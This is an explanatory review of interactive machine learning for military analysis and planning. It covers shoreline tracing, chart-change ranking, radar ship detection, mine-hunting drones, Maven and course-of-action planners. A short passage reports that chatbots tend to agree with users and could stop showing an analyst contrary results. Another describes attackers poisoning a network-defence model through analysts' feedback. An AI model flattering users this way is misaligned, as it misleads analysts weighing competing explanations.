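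One common measure is how much the model's answers vary when it is run repeatedly with random parts switched off. This did no better than choosing at random which guesses to correct, however many corrections the researchers allowed. A second measure, which did better, used a separate model to predict the size of each error and then scaled the predictions to fit the errors on a set of images kept aside for the purpose. GRAIT could not easily copy this from a cold start, because it has no labelled images to keep aside. The soil model also stayed fixed while the simulated expert corrected its guesses, so the experiment tested ways of finding errors and not whether the corrections improved the model.

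### Tracing hills and dunes in three dimensions

Studer and colleagues extended GRAIT to features with height, such as hills and coastal dunes. Each pixel now has a height or depth as well as its colours, which together make up the four features in the worked example. The analyst traces the outline as before. The software then adds points inside the outline, either along spokes, on a grid or along contour lines, and builds a mesh that the analyst can turn and zoom. The inner points are only for display; the analyst can't correct them, and the classifier doesn't learn from them.

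Once the analyst has traced one hill, the software can look for another. It classifies the whole image, finds the three neighbouring columns of pixels with the highest total confidence, and starts at the highest point within them (or the lowest, if the analyst is looking for hollows). The analyst can drag this starting point somewhere better, for example from the rim of a plateau to its centre.

Finding a second hill exposed a problem with the labels. The search lines for the first hill can run all the way to the edge of the image, and the software labels everything beyond that hill as "not hill". If a line crosses the second hill, the model learns to classify that hill as "not hill" too. The tool therefore discards what it has learned and retrains using only a rectangle around the hills already traced.

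The researchers demonstrated the software on Dog Knobs, a group of hills in northeastern Arizona, using satellite images and height data from the US Geological Survey. They didn't test its accuracy or how well analysts could use it. It also couldn't yet save or export a finished 3D shape.

### How accurate the tool was

The 2019 study tested GRAIT on four sets of four images. With no earlier examples to learn from, GRAIT placed 84% of its points correctly, so the user had to move about one in six. This is a good result for such a simple classifier, and it suggests that a few minutes of tracing can teach a model something useful.

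The study doesn't show whether GRAIT saves time, because it focused on the accuracy of the points and the researchers didn't compare how long the same outlines took by hand. They didn't measure workload either. They kept the limit at two expected errors throughout, so the results can't show whether a limit of one, four or eight would have suited people better. Michael and colleagues acknowledge this and say they left research on users for later.

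Sixteen images is also a small test. The 2024 patent application reports a larger one, on 50 overhead images of the beach at Duck, North Carolina, from January 2016. The software had to trace both the shoreline and the outer edge of the surf, which moved a good deal with the weather. A program, rather than an analyst, compared each point with a stored tracing and moved it if it was more than 2 pixels off for the shoreline or 12 pixels off for the surf. The researchers set these limits by measuring how much several analysts' tracings varied.

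| Version of the tool | Shoreline | Surf edge | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept all its labels | 69.0% | 60.0% | 64.8% |
| Cleared its labels every 5 images | 70.7% | 72.2% | 71.4% |
| Cleared its labels and chose new features every 25 images | 75.1% | 72.8% | 74.0% |

The ordinary version did much worse than in 2019, even on the shoreline alone. Differences in the images and in the definition of a correct point may explain some of the gap, but the 84% figure now seems to apply only to short runs of similar images. Clearing the labels every five images, instead of keeping them all, raised accuracy on the surf edge by 12 percentage points. It made little difference to the shoreline, which changed less. This is an example of concept drift, because labels from earlier images of the surf were a poor guide to later ones.

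The software achieved the highest overall score, 77.0%, by keeping several models and using the one with the best recent record for each new point. That figure is probably a little optimistic. It depended heavily on how far back "recent" went, and the researchers report the setting that scored best, which an analyst starting on a new beach would not know.

### Johnson Lake

The shrunken lake that caused the shoreline tool's error was Johnson Lake in Washington State, one of the four places in the 2019 study. The water's edge was in roughly the same position in the first three images but had receded in the fourth, where a person could see the new shoreline clearly.

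According to Michael and colleagues, the classifier had overfitted to location. Some pixels that were water in the first three images were dry ground in the fourth. Their colour had changed, but their row and column had not, so many of their nearest neighbours in the collection were probably still water pixels from the earlier images.

The same neighbours also determine the uncertainty. If they are close and all labelled "water", the formula gives a low value for *U*, whether or not "water" is correct. So the estimate was too low just when the model was doing badly. Neither the analyst nor the part of the software that sets how many points to show gets a warning.

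Michael and colleagues use this fourth image for their example of a tool that gets eight points out of ten wrong. If the tool was meant to get two wrong, its estimated error rate must have been about 0.2, when the true rate was 0.8. The figure of eight is invented, but the shrunken lake and the low uncertainty estimate both come from the study.

Clearing old labels every five images, which helped at Duck, would not have prevented this, because the problem arose on the fourth image. Clearing them after every image might have, but the analyst would then lose most of the benefit of having trained the model on earlier images. Removing location from the features would also help at Johnson Lake, but the model would perform somewhat worse on images where the water stays put and location is a good clue.

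An uncertainty estimate based only on the data therefore can't reliably regulate an analyst's workload. It is most likely to fail when conditions change, which is also when the analyst has the most to correct. Better estimates would solve only part of the problem, because even an exact count of GRAIT's wrong points would not measure how hard they were to fix or how tired the analyst was. Two errors might take a few seconds to fix on a crisp lake shore but need careful thought on a blurred surf line.

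### Using the corrections to improve the estimate

The analyst's corrections may supply the missing information. If an analyst keeps moving points that the model was sure of, the model's uncertainty estimates are too low, and the software can raise them. Bishof, Scheuerman and Michael (2023), in *Closed-Loop Uncertainty*, tested this idea on a much simpler task than tracing a lake. A curve on a graph fell from a high level to a low one, and a user marked where it seemed to become low. The software predicted that place, gave its confidence, and then learned from the user's mark. Each of the 30 runs began from a cold start and had 35 curves in five stages. The first stage had clean, sudden drops, the second had gradual ones, and the last three added different kinds of noise.

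The researchers compared two ways of estimating confidence. The ordinary method used only the data. The "closed-loop" method adjusted the ordinary estimate up or down, using a program rewarded for bringing confidence closer to the software's recent success rate. The score was 1 minus the average gap between the stated confidence and the actual success rate, so a perfect score was 1. The closed-loop method improved the score by about 45% on average. For example, when the software's guess counted as correct if it fell within a tenth of the graph's width from the user's mark, the score rose from 0.44 to 0.70.

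This is a large improvement, but a score of 0.70 still means the confidence was off by about 30 percentage points on average. An error that size would badly distort GRAIT's batch sizes. If the true error rate were 0.2 and the estimate were 0.5, the analyst would see four points at a time instead of ten. In this experiment the ordinary estimates tended to be too cautious, the reverse of the problem at Johnson Lake.

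The closed-loop method also did worse than the ordinary one on the first curve of the second and third stages, just after the type of curve had changed. It could not detect the change until the user corrected a wrong guess. The ordinary method did better partly by luck, because it was underconfident throughout and accuracy had suddenly dropped closer to its confidence level. On the following curves, the closed-loop method soon did better again.

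At Johnson Lake, that first bad guess would be a whole batch of points. The analyst would have to fix the eight errors, or a good many of them, before the software detected a problem. Michael and colleagues foresaw this difficulty in 2020, which is why they put their question about workload before the corrections. A person can see at a glance that most of the points are misplaced and press "too much" without moving any of them. The software could then raise its uncertainty estimates and offer a smaller batch. *Modeled Cognitive Feedback to Calibrate Uncertainty for Interactive Learning*, by Scheueman, Bishof and Michael, proposes simulating the operator so that the software need not wait for feedback at all.

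## Military analysis tasks that have been studied

Besides tracing shorelines with GRAIT, researchers and armed forces have tried or proposed machine learning models for sea charts, radar images, sonar, text, video and network alerts. The person's task can range from deciding whether a chart change could endanger a ship to only moving a box a few pixels on a radar image. With some of the systems that armed forces now use, it is hard to tell whether the model learns anything from the people who check its output.

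### Sea charts

The clearest defence example of analysts' decisions training a model is FRED (Find and Rank ENC Differences), which the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) built with the Naval Research Laboratory and Oak Ridge National Laboratory. An ENC, or electronic navigational chart, is the digital map that ships use to avoid rocks and shallow water. NGA analysts receive a fast-growing volume of chart data and have to find the critical changes within a 28-day cycle (Barker, 2026, *FRED*).

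The work goes like this:

1. An analyst subscribes to the charts for an area. If a chart's coverage changes or disappears, the software suggests new or replacement charts, and the analyst chooses.
2. The software fetches each new version of a chart and compares it with the old one. It uses a set of rules to sort the differences into "Critical" and "Non-Critical", and marks those the rules can't settle "Eyes-On".
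3. A model called DALE predicts whether each Eyes-On change is critical and gives a confidence score.
4. The analyst looks at the two versions side by side and confirms or corrects the prediction. The decision becomes training data for DALE.

According to Barker, the agency "continually" retrains DALE in this way, and the model is now over 80% accurate. Barker doesn't say who retrains the model or how often, how the agency measured its accuracy, or whether FRED is in routine use.

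The accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the changes were critical. If 200 out of 1,000 Eyes-On changes were critical, a model that called all 1,000 non-critical would be 80% accurate but would miss every new wreck. The share of critical changes that DALE catches is a more useful measure for safety at sea.

There is also a gap in what DALE can learn, because its training decisions come from Eyes-On changes. If a rule wrongly files a new rock under "Non-Critical", apparently no analyst corrects the error and DALE never gets the example. The gap may grow, because the agency eventually wants analysts to review only the most marginal changes. DALE could then make confident but wrong predictions about some type of change for a long time before anyone noticed, which might lead to the lost ship that Arthur and colleagues imagined. Sending analysts a small random sample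 of the confident predictions would help guard against this with fairly little extra work.

### Changes on the ground

FRED is unusual. *Operational Change Detection for Geographical Information* (2025), a review of methods for keeping maps up to date, calls active learning "understudied" for this purpose, although large digital companies already use it to manage their data. Researchers have also used interactive learning to detect changes at airfields and to edit digital maps, because automatic mapping software regularly makes mistakes that an analyst has to find.

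Comparing two satellite images by computer produces a long list of differences, most of which don't matter to the analyst. An older study, *Predicting Relevant Change in High Resolution Satellite Imagery*, trained a model on the areas an analyst had already reviewed. The model then predicted which of the remaining areas held a relevant change, so that the analyst could look at those first. Of the four types of classifier compared, a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, did slightly better than the others. Because the model learns what the analyst cares about as well as what has changed, it is useful on a long mission, but it probably has to be retrained from scratch when the mission changes from, say, counting aircraft to watching for new roads.

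In *Active learning for interactive satellite image change detection*, Sahbi, Deschamps and Stoian (2021) describe a system in which an annotator views pairs of satellite images and marks whether the change in each pair is relevant. The system updates its model from these labels and selects pairs that are typical of the whole collection, different from one another and hard for the model to classify. Two of the three researchers worked at the defence company Thales, but the team tested the method on tornado damage, where it compared well with earlier methods. Tornado damage is probably easier to detect than most military changes, because nobody is trying to hide it.

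### Ships and aircraft in overhead images

*Ship Detection in SAR Images with Human-in-the-Loop* (Jia and Xu, 2024), from Fudan University in China, gives the most detailed numbers. Jia and Xu used corrections from three annotators to improve a model that detects ships in synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images. The model had been trained on an existing collection of ship images and did poorly on 30 new ones from Gaofen-3, a Chinese radar satellite.

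In each round, the software gave the annotators about 10% of its detections, choosing some because the model's predictions were uncertain and others for variety. The annotators adjusted the boxes around ships and labelled false alarms with what they actually showed, such as a bridge, a piece of coast or a patch of sea. The researchers used these extra labels to train a second model solely to reject false alarms. They then retrained both models and started the next round. They used the first 20 images for corrections, in two batches of ten, and the last ten for testing.

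| Stage | Samples corrected | Ships found | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any corrections | – | 59.6% | 28.1% |
| First ten images, round 1 | 121 | 65.6% | 23.6% |
| Round 2 | 108 | 70.2% | 19.8% |
| Round 3 | 66 | 73.0% | 17.9% |
| Next ten images, round 1 | 168 | 81.4% | 13.2% |
| Round 2 | 145 | 86.1% | 12.3% |
| Round 3 | 96 | 89.4% | 11.1% |

The model gained about 30 percentage points from 704 corrections. The biggest single gain, 8.4 points, came when the annotators moved to new images. Each third pass over the same ten images added only about three points. This suggests that an analyst with limited time would improve the model more by correcting new images than by revisiting old ones.

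It is less clear that the software chose the right samples to correct. Jia and Xu measure the uncertainty about what an object is as 1 minus the gap between the model's two highest scores. This makes sense, because an object that scores 0.55 for "ship" and 0.40 for "coast" gets an uncertainty of 0.85, while one that scores 0.95 and 0.03 gets 0.08. To measure the uncertainty about where the box should go, they run the model several times with random parts switched off, calculate how much each box overlaps the others on average, and subtract the gap between the two highest averages from 1. But if every run gives exactly the same box, all the averages are 1 and the gap is 0, so the published formula assigns the maximum uncertainty to the boxes the model places most consistently.

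The researchers may have used a different formula in the software. They didn't compare their selection with a random 10% of detections, so the improvement may have little to do with how the software chose the samples. In the experiment on soil layers, a similar measure based on repeated runs did no better than chance at finding errors.

There are other reasons to be careful with the 89.4%. The annotators seem to have labelled the ten test images by correcting the model's output as well. If so, a ship that neither they nor the model detected would not count as missed. The annotators also changed only 5 to 10% of the samples in each training round, so the model was mostly learning from its own unchanged predictions. Jia and Xu were aware of this danger and told annotators who corrected one ship to mark any missed ships near it too, because training treats anything unmarked as background.

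The annotators could also check the radar images against ordinary maps and AIS, the system by which ships broadcast their identity and position. Naval analysts use AIS too, but the ships they most want to find may have it switched off. Even in this study, the researchers could match only 2,014 of 3,783 ships to an AIS record, partly because AIS coverage was incomplete.

Jia and Xu refer to "expert users" but don't describe the annotators' experience. They counted corrections but didn't time them. The annotators had to wait for retraining between rounds, so this is human-in-the-loop learning but not interactive learning in the strict sense.

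Imbert, Dashyan and colleagues (2022) combined uncertainty and variety in a similar way in *Improving performance of aircraft detection in satellite imagery*. They worked at Preligens, a French company that analyses satellite images, and they note that good labels for this task need military experts, whose time is scarce. They report results "better or competitive" compared with other active learning methods. Because these results come from a vendor, there is reason for someone else to test the method. The results also don't establish how much of the experts' time it would save.

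### Mines and submarines

US Navy sailors used to go through underwater drone footage themselves to tell explosives from harmless objects such as fish traps. gCaptain's *The Wartime Secretary of the Navy* reports that AI models on the drones now do most of this sorting. Sailors still review images before they clear a shipping zone or enemy waters.

The project appears to be AMMO, which the Navy runs with the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology. ExecutiveBiz lists five companies that signed agreements in autumn 2022 to build tools for tracking, changing and redeploying the Navy's models, so that the models would stay useful when the seabed, the mission or the enemy's equipment changed. Verdict cites DIU's finding that a model update now takes a few days instead of six months, and gCaptain reports less than a week. Updates are faster partly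 because the Navy can send a new model to a drone that has surfaced and no longer has to lift the drone out of the sea.

gCaptain also reports that missions need ten fewer sailors and take two days less. These savings could come from having a model on the drone at all, rather than from updating it quickly, and neither figure says how many mines the drones miss.

Developers retrain the models in AMMO. DIU's *Arize Ai — AMMO* describes software that monitors the models and groups incoming data so that developers can spot new targets faster. It isn't clear whether a sailor's verdict on an image ever becomes a training label. If it does, the Navy gets labels from every mission without extra labelling work, but those labels include the sailors' mistakes. A mine that a sailor dismissed as a fish trap would teach the model to ignore similar mines, and the error might go unnoticed for a long time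 because nobody has much reason to re-examine an object labelled as a fish trap.

The Navy is extending this approach. *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (Axios, 2025) reports new funding for one of the five companies to keep developing and retraining models for underwater drones, no longer only for mines. *Lockheed Martin, US Navy test AI-powered SensorMAX sonar at RIMPAC 26* (Singsit, August 2026) reports a demonstration of a "retrainable" AI sonar for hunting submarines at RIMPAC, a large multinational naval exercise. "Retrainable" could mean that sonar operators correct the model at sea, which would be interactive learning, or that engineers retrain it on shore some weeks later, which would not.

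### Documents and translation

Analysts also have to sort reports, and the closest detailed experiment on this task is civilian. *Human-in-the-loop Technical Document Annotation* (Fung, Li and colleagues, 2024), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, tested software that helps people sort documents into categories. The user reads and labels a document. The software learns from the label, suggests labels for other documents and recommends which one to read next. It also uses a topic model, which groups documents by the words they have in common, to give the user some initial suggestions.

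The first study compared groups of users who worked with different versions of the software for about an hour. On average, users who had both active learning and a newer kind of topic model, based on a neural network, produced the best labels. The researchers then gave real planning documents, on subjects such as preparing towns for natural disasters, to six experts in that field, three for each of two topic models. The newer model again did better overall. The researchers also report that the software saved the experts time compared with labelling by hand. The group of experts was small, but this is one of the few studies of its kind to test people who do this work as their job.

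The classifier needed at least 30 labelled documents before its predictions became accurate. An analyst with 5,000 reports on a familiar subject has ample time to label that many, but one with only 25 reports in a sudden crisis would have read them all before the model became useful.

Intelligence reports also differ from planning documents in that their writers may be mistaken or lying, and the analyst has to decide which to read first as well as what each is about. A model that puts 95% of reports in the right category could still leave an urgent warning to be read last. Fung and colleagues also note that large language models have changed the field. These models can sort text without labelled examples, which weakens the case for collecting labels here too.

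The interactive translation program mentioned earlier, which suggests a new translation after each corrected letter, comes from a 2014 study by González-Rubio and Casacuberta. Michael and colleagues propose it as a model for defence. The program starts with a sentence that it predicts will be useful for training. If it suggests "the convoy left the door at dawn" and the user changes the "d" of "door" to a "p", it might change the word to "port". It learns from the finished sentence before moving to the next.

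The program doubled translation quality per user action, measured by a score that researchers use to compare translation programs. A translator won't necessarily finish in half the time, because they have to read the new suggestion after each correction.

An interactive translation program could halve the number of keystrokes and still be slower. Suppose reading a draft takes 10 seconds and each keystroke takes 0.3 seconds. Fixing an ordinary machine translation with 20 keystrokes takes 10 + (20 × 0.3) = 16 seconds. The interactive program might need only 10 keystrokes, but if the user spends one second rereading after each, the sentence takes 10 + (10 × 1.3) = 23 seconds. These figures are invented, and someone who rereads quickly might be faster with the interactive program, but only timing real translators would show which is faster. Machine translation has also improved greatly since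 2014, so there are usually far fewer errors to correct.

### Video

Drones and cameras record far more video than analysts can watch. Michael and colleagues think defence could learn from JAABA, the Janelia Automatic Animal Behavior Annotator, which biologists developed to study how animals behave.

To use JAABA, a biologist marks some video frames in which an animal performs a behaviour and names the behaviour, for example "jump". JAABA learns from the animal's recorded path, not directly from the picture. It then predicts where the behaviour occurs in that video and in a library of others, and shows how confident it is in its predictions. The biologist checks the doubtful parts, adds more labels and repeats the process until the classifier is good enough. According to Michael and colleagues, researchers used JAABA to build the first machine-learning behaviour classifier to cover a diverse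 set of animals.

This is attractive for defence because users can create a new category as they work. An analyst who notices lorries stopping briefly at the same bend could name that behaviour, mark a few examples and search a month of footage for more, without waiting for a developer to add it.

But JAABA needs reliable paths to learn from. A camera fixed above a few animals can supply them. Tracking is harder in drone video because the camera moves, trees and buildings hide vehicles, and the software may join the paths of two similar lorries into one. The analyst would then be correcting tracking errors, while the model would be trained on those corrections as if they were about behaviour. JAABA's success with animals is therefore only modest evidence that the same method would work on military video.

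### Network alerts and visual analytics

Security software watches an organisation's network and raises an alert when it detects something suspicious. An analyst decides which alerts to investigate and which to dismiss, and these decisions could serve as labels. Jia and Xu mention a roughly similar earlier system by Fan and colleagues, which combines active learning with a visual display. People label network activity in rounds to help the software detect anomalies.

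In the 2026 position paper *Visual Analytics for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Lavigne, Kortemaa and colleagues propose more broadly that military AI be built around visual analytics. They come mostly from defence laboratories, military academies and research institutes in NATO countries. *VILOD* (2025), a paper on an image-labelling tool, describes visual analytics as combining automatic analysis with displays that the user can explore and manipulate. Under the proposal, the user would repeatedly see the AI's results, examine the data behind them and send back feedback, and would still make the decisions.

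Network defence is one of their two main examples. They complain that AI tools often report only the sign they have detected, such as a suspicious connection, and leave out the context an analyst needs to judge it. An analyst who has to guess will also give the model poor labels. They add that someone investigating a past attack needs a display with different information from the one used by someone keeping the network running.

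Their other example is intelligence analysis. AI could find patterns in large streams of sensor data, and the analyst could then trace each pattern to its sources and work out why it matters. Lavigne and colleagues worry that chatbots tend to agree with the user. This is a serious problem for an analyst who has to weigh competing explanations. It could get worse in a system that learns from her feedback, because if she rejects every result that contradicts her theory, the model may stop showing her any. Lavigne and colleagues suggest displaying which sources the AI favoured and how it reached its conclusion.

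Feedback has another weakness in network defence, because the enemy produces much of the data. An attacker could send thousands of harmless messages that resemble a planned attack. Analysts would correctly dismiss them, the model would learn that such messages are safe, and the real attack could pass without an alert. To guard against manipulated data, Lavigne and colleagues propose that the staff of a security operations centre, who already watch the network for attacks, also monitor the centre's AI. The staff could set suspect data aside, go back to an older version of a model or schedule retraining on a particular problem.

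This seems sensible, but it gives up some of the speed that makes interactive learning attractive. That may be acceptable on a network under attack but not for an analyst tracing a lake. The position paper reports no experiment, so how well its plan would work is still unknown.

Analysts judge only the alerts they receive, so their feedback helps correct the model's false alarms, but the model gets no correction for attacks that raised no alert until someone discovers the damage.

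### Maven and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency

The largest military AI system with published user numbers is probably Maven. Its current form, the Maven Smart System, is a Palantir product that combines data and intelligence from many sources and speeds up target selection. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reported in September that the system had over 100,000 users, up from about 50,000 in January. A Pentagon official linked the growth to Operation Epic Fury, part of the conflict with Iran. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that Maven had helped the US military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, which is about 340 a day.

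Most of those users are probably not image analysts. Edwards (2026) reported in *Cameron Stanley* that Maven now supports logistics, readiness and budgeting, and Croxton (2026) quoted an official's estimate in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* that it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. Vincent (2026) described in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* an expansion of licences that took effect on 1 October. A budget officer who uses Maven has no vehicle detections to correct, so the number of users is a poor guide to how many people could be teaching its models.

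Harper reports Stanley as saying that the Pentagon develops the algorithms and sends them out, and that the military's operational users then rework "the process" to make it better. This rework could mean sending back corrected detections or rearranging the steps of a job around the software. Harper doesn't make clear whether an analyst's correction changes a deployed Maven model, how soon it would do so or who would retrain the model.

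Computing power may limit how often these models can be retrained. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, told the same conference that the department can't train a model on classified data in commercial data centres, and that secure computing is scarce and expensive. He wants government-owned data centres and portable computing for troops in the field. The shortage matters most for large models, and much less for a small classifier like GRAIT's.

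Information about the Pentagon's AI work may become harder to find. The Pentagon has renamed its AI office and redesigned the office's website. Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that experts were urging the office to publish as much about its work as it used to.

The NGA has a lead role in Maven's work with images. Albon (2025), in *Geospatial-intelligence agency aims for more AI resources in 2025*, reported that the agency had to invest more in data labelling and in computing power to run its models. This suggests that analysts' everyday corrections were not providing enough labels, since the agency would have less reason to seek funding for labelling if most labels came free from normal work. Its director at the time, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, also wanted more trust between analysts and AI systems, and a standard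 government method for judging the risks of AI models. The agency had created two director posts for AI standards and programmes, and an executive post to lead AI operations.

FRED shows that the same agency can feed analysts' decisions back into a model when the task is narrow and each decision is a simple choice between critical and non-critical. Finding military equipment in images worldwide is a much bigger task with many more categories, and a single analyst's mistake could spread to every user of a shared model. The agency may have good reasons to keep labelling and analysis separate for this task, even if that slows the work.

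The table groups the main systems and studies by how close they came to real military use.

| Stage | System or study | Who checks or corrects | Does the model learn from it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field use | Maven (Harper) | Military users | Not established |
| Field use | AMMO mine detection (gCaptain, DIU) | Sailors | Developers retrain it within days; use of sailors' verdicts not established |
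| Field demonstration | SensorMAX sonar (Singsit) | Not established | "Retrainable", but by whom is not established |
| Work with serving analysts | FRED sea charts (Barker) | NGA analysts | Yes, "continually"; routine use not established |
| Laboratory test, military type of task | Radar ship detection (Jia and Xu) | Three annotators, background not given | Yes, after each round |
| Laboratory test, civilian task | Document sorting (Fung and colleagues) | Study volunteers and civilian experts | Yes, during the task |
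| Laboratory test, civilian task | Translation and JAABA (Michael and colleagues) | Translation users and biologists | Yes, during the task |
| Proposal | Visual analytics for network defence and intelligence (Lavigne and colleagues) | Military analysts | Planned, with checks before retraining |

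## Teaching planning systems through commanders' feedback

Planning systems produce courses of action, which are possible ways to carry out a mission. Each one sets out which units go where and what they do there. Military staffs usually draft several, and the commander picks one or asks for changes. Machines can now draft them too, and in principle they could learn from the commander's response, much as GRAIT learns from an analyst's tracing.

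Human feedback is harder to use for planning because there is rarely one right answer. Two good commanders may disagree about whether to cross a river by one bridge or two, whereas two analysts marking a point on a shoreline will put it in nearly the same place. *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process* warns that mathematical estimates can't capture the whole of war, and gives US defence secretary Robert McNamara's reliance on body counts as an example.

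Results also come late, since a plan can take days to play out, and by then nobody can find out how the rejected one would have done. The outcome may depend more on the weather or the enemy's mistakes than on the quality of the plan. The commander's opinion is seldom the only one, since intelligence officers, supply officers and subordinate commanders may all comment on the draft.

### Scoring plans with fixed rules

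One way round this is to score plans and have the machine search for the one that earns the most points. Corbett (2026), in *AGAMOTTO*, tried this at the US Army Cyber Institute. A simulated squad of about ten soldiers had to destroy an enemy squad in a copy of a training village in California. Corbett used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives points for the results and gradually favours the actions that earn the most. The program gained 5 points for destroying the enemy squad and lost 5 if its own squad died. Individual deaths were worth about half a point each, and every decision that took the squad closer to the enemy earned 0.002 points.

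Training took under four hours on a gaming computer, within the six-hour limit that Corbett considers realistic for small units. But the standard version never destroyed the enemy squad. Corbett thinks training settled too early on a mediocre solution. The reason may be that the squad could earn up to 10 points for moving closer over an attempt's maximum of 5,000 steps, twice the reward for winning. In one version, with no bonus for exploring, it averaged 8.20 points per attempt without killing anyone, and it can only have earned those points by moving closer. The one version that recorded any enemy kills scored only 2.04.

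A commander would have seen the mistake at once, which is a fairly good argument for letting commanders comment on plans.

### Five kinds of feedback

*Scalable Interactive Machine Learning for Future Command and Control* (Madison, Novoseller and colleagues, 2024) lists several ways for people to guide a planning system. The examples here are invented.

| Feedback | What the commander does | What a model can learn |
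|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Writes "keep the reserve west of the river" | A goal or limit, if it interprets the words correctly |
| Demonstration | Draws up a plan | What a competent planner does in this situation, but not why |
| Correction | Moves one company to another bridge | Which part was wrong and what should replace it |
| Rating | Gives the plan 6 out of 10 | How good the plan is overall, but not which part lost the marks |
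| Comparison | Chooses plan A over plan B | Which of the two is better, but not by how much |

All five tell the machine something about the commander's judgement, so they count as self-reported cognitive feedback.

Giving a language model more detail doesn't always improve its results. In a wargame at the US Army's Command and General Staff College, officers used a language model to judge what would happen on each turn. Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* (2026) reports that when they described every friendly action in detail, the results consistently favoured their own side. A shorter prompt, with only the main effort and key tasks, gave results they found more realistic. This is useful practical guidance, but the officers judged the realism themselves and did not measure it.

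Demonstrations are attractive because a leader has to write a plan anyway. Corbett proposes using that plan as a starting point for reinforcement learning. Some methods would only imitate the plan, but Corbett prefers one that still awards points for completing the mission, so that the machine can improve on what the leader wrote. Neither approach has been tested in AGAMOTTO yet.

### Learning from a choice between two plans

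Comparisons are easy to give, and they avoid the problem that one officer's 6 out of 10 is another's 8. The standard formula turns the scores of two plans into the probability that a person will prefer the first:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the model's current scores for the two plans, and exp(*x*) is *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power *x*. The probability is 0.5 when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as A's score rises further above B's.

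Suppose plan A takes 6 hours and will probably lose four vehicles, while plan B takes 10 hours and will probably lose one. The model initially deducts 0.2 points per hour and 0.5 points per vehicle lost.

- Plan A scores −(6 × 0.2) − (4 × 0.5) = −3.2.
- Plan B scores −(10 × 0.2) − (1 × 0.5) = −2.5.
- The difference r_A − r_B is −0.7, so the model gives a probability of 1/(1 + exp(0.7)), or about 33%, that the commander will choose A.

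If she chooses A, training raises the penalty for time and lowers the penalty for vehicles. With penalties of 0.3 per hour and 0.4 per vehicle, both plans would score −3.4 and the probability would be 50%. A single choice would normally change the penalties by much less than that. *Preference Elicitation for Multi-objective Combinatorial Optimization* (2025) learns the weights in a planning objective in this way. A separate program then searches for the plan that scores best with those weights.

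The formula allows for inconsistent choices, but it can't identify why a commander made a particular choice. If she rejected plan B because she knew its bridge was too weak for tanks, but the model doesn't score bridge strength, it will instead infer that she values speed.

Comparing two plans also can't supply an idea that both lack. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe an exercise in which US Army students wrote policy responses to a Chinese cyber-attack. Neither the students nor their language model brought up Taiwan, and the lead facilitator had to point out the omission.

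### The Army Research Laboratory's 2024 programme

Madison and colleagues, most of them at the US Army Research Laboratory, propose a three-part research programme for machines that learn from a whole headquarters. They review other people's experiments but report none of their own.

The planning algorithms would combine different kinds of feedback from many people at several levels of command. Most existing methods learn from one person, or treat a group as if it were one person. Methods that break a task into levels usually have only two, many fewer than an army has, and take human feedback at only one of them.

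In the work on teams, the researchers would decide who does what. For example, some staff might prepare data while others check incoming reports for enemy deception. The researchers also want to find out which people work well with AI and how to keep their trust in line with what the system can do.

Scaling means the same system should work with minutes or days of planning time, and with two advisers or two hundred. If time is short, it might just ask the commander to pick a plan. With a day, it could run more simulations and ask for detailed comments. The US Army tells commanders to use a third of their time for their own planning and leave the rest to subordinates. A leader with 12 hours before an attack therefore has four hours to plan, and Corbett's standard training run would take 3.8 of them.

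In 2024, Madison and colleagues expected smaller applications to spread within five years and advanced systems by 2040. Tools that draft plans have reached exercises sooner than this forecast suggests, but public progress has been slower on systems that learn from many people at several levels.

### COA-GPT

Two of the laboratory's researchers tested part of the idea in *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024). They gave a language model the mission, the terrain, a list of units and short extracts from military doctrine. They used GPT-4 Turbo, or GPT-4 Vision when the input included a map image. The model drafted a plan within seconds, and the user could then ask for changes in ordinary English.

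The battles took place in a modified version of the computer game StarCraft II. Sixteen friendly units, mostly tanks, had to cross a river, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective. The enemy followed a simple script, mostly defending fixed positions at the crossings. A plan earned 10 points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and lost 10 for each friendly unit destroyed and each retreat across a bridge.

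The researchers compared COA-GPT with two reinforcement-learning methods, each tested with two kinds of input, and with a human expert who played the scenario 15 times. One of the learning methods started from a human demonstration and needed 112,000 simulated battles to train.

Each COA-GPT plan went through two revisions in response to comments. The first comment was to have both friendly aviation units attack the enemy's aviation. The second was to send only the scout to one of the bridges and split the other ground units into two groups, each heading for enemy artillery.

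Before any feedback, the text-only version of COA-GPT had a higher average score than all the reinforcement-learning methods. The version with the map image matched them at first and overtook them after feedback. Feedback raised scores and made them more consistent, and the best version's final score was 3.4% below the human expert's. COA-GPT also lost more friendly units than the other methods. Goecks and Waytowich think this may be because it gave each unit one order at the start to follow to the end, while the other methods and the human could keep changing orders.

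This is a strong result for a system with no training on the scenario, but it is weaker evidence about commanders' feedback than it seems. The researchers wrote both comments in advance and used them on every plan. They showed that the model could follow two sensible instructions, and any method might improve if someone told it where to send its aircraft. The 50 simulated battles for each version are also a smaller sample than they appear, because they were ten runs of each of five plans in a game that plays out almost the same way every time.

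The comments changed the text the model was working from, but not the model itself. Unless someone saves them, they will not carry over to the next mission. COA-GPT therefore has a human in the loop, but it does not learn from that human the way GRAIT does.

### What exercises have added since

The US Air Force tested planning tools in a series of 2025 experiments called DASH, the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. In the second experiment, according to Air University, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour and were about as accurate as people. Breaking Defense (2025) quotes a general who said that some of the plans would not work and that people would have to check them "for the foreseeable future". At one minute per plan, checking 6,000 would take 100 hours. A machine that learns from commanders therefore has to be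 very selective about which plans it shows them.

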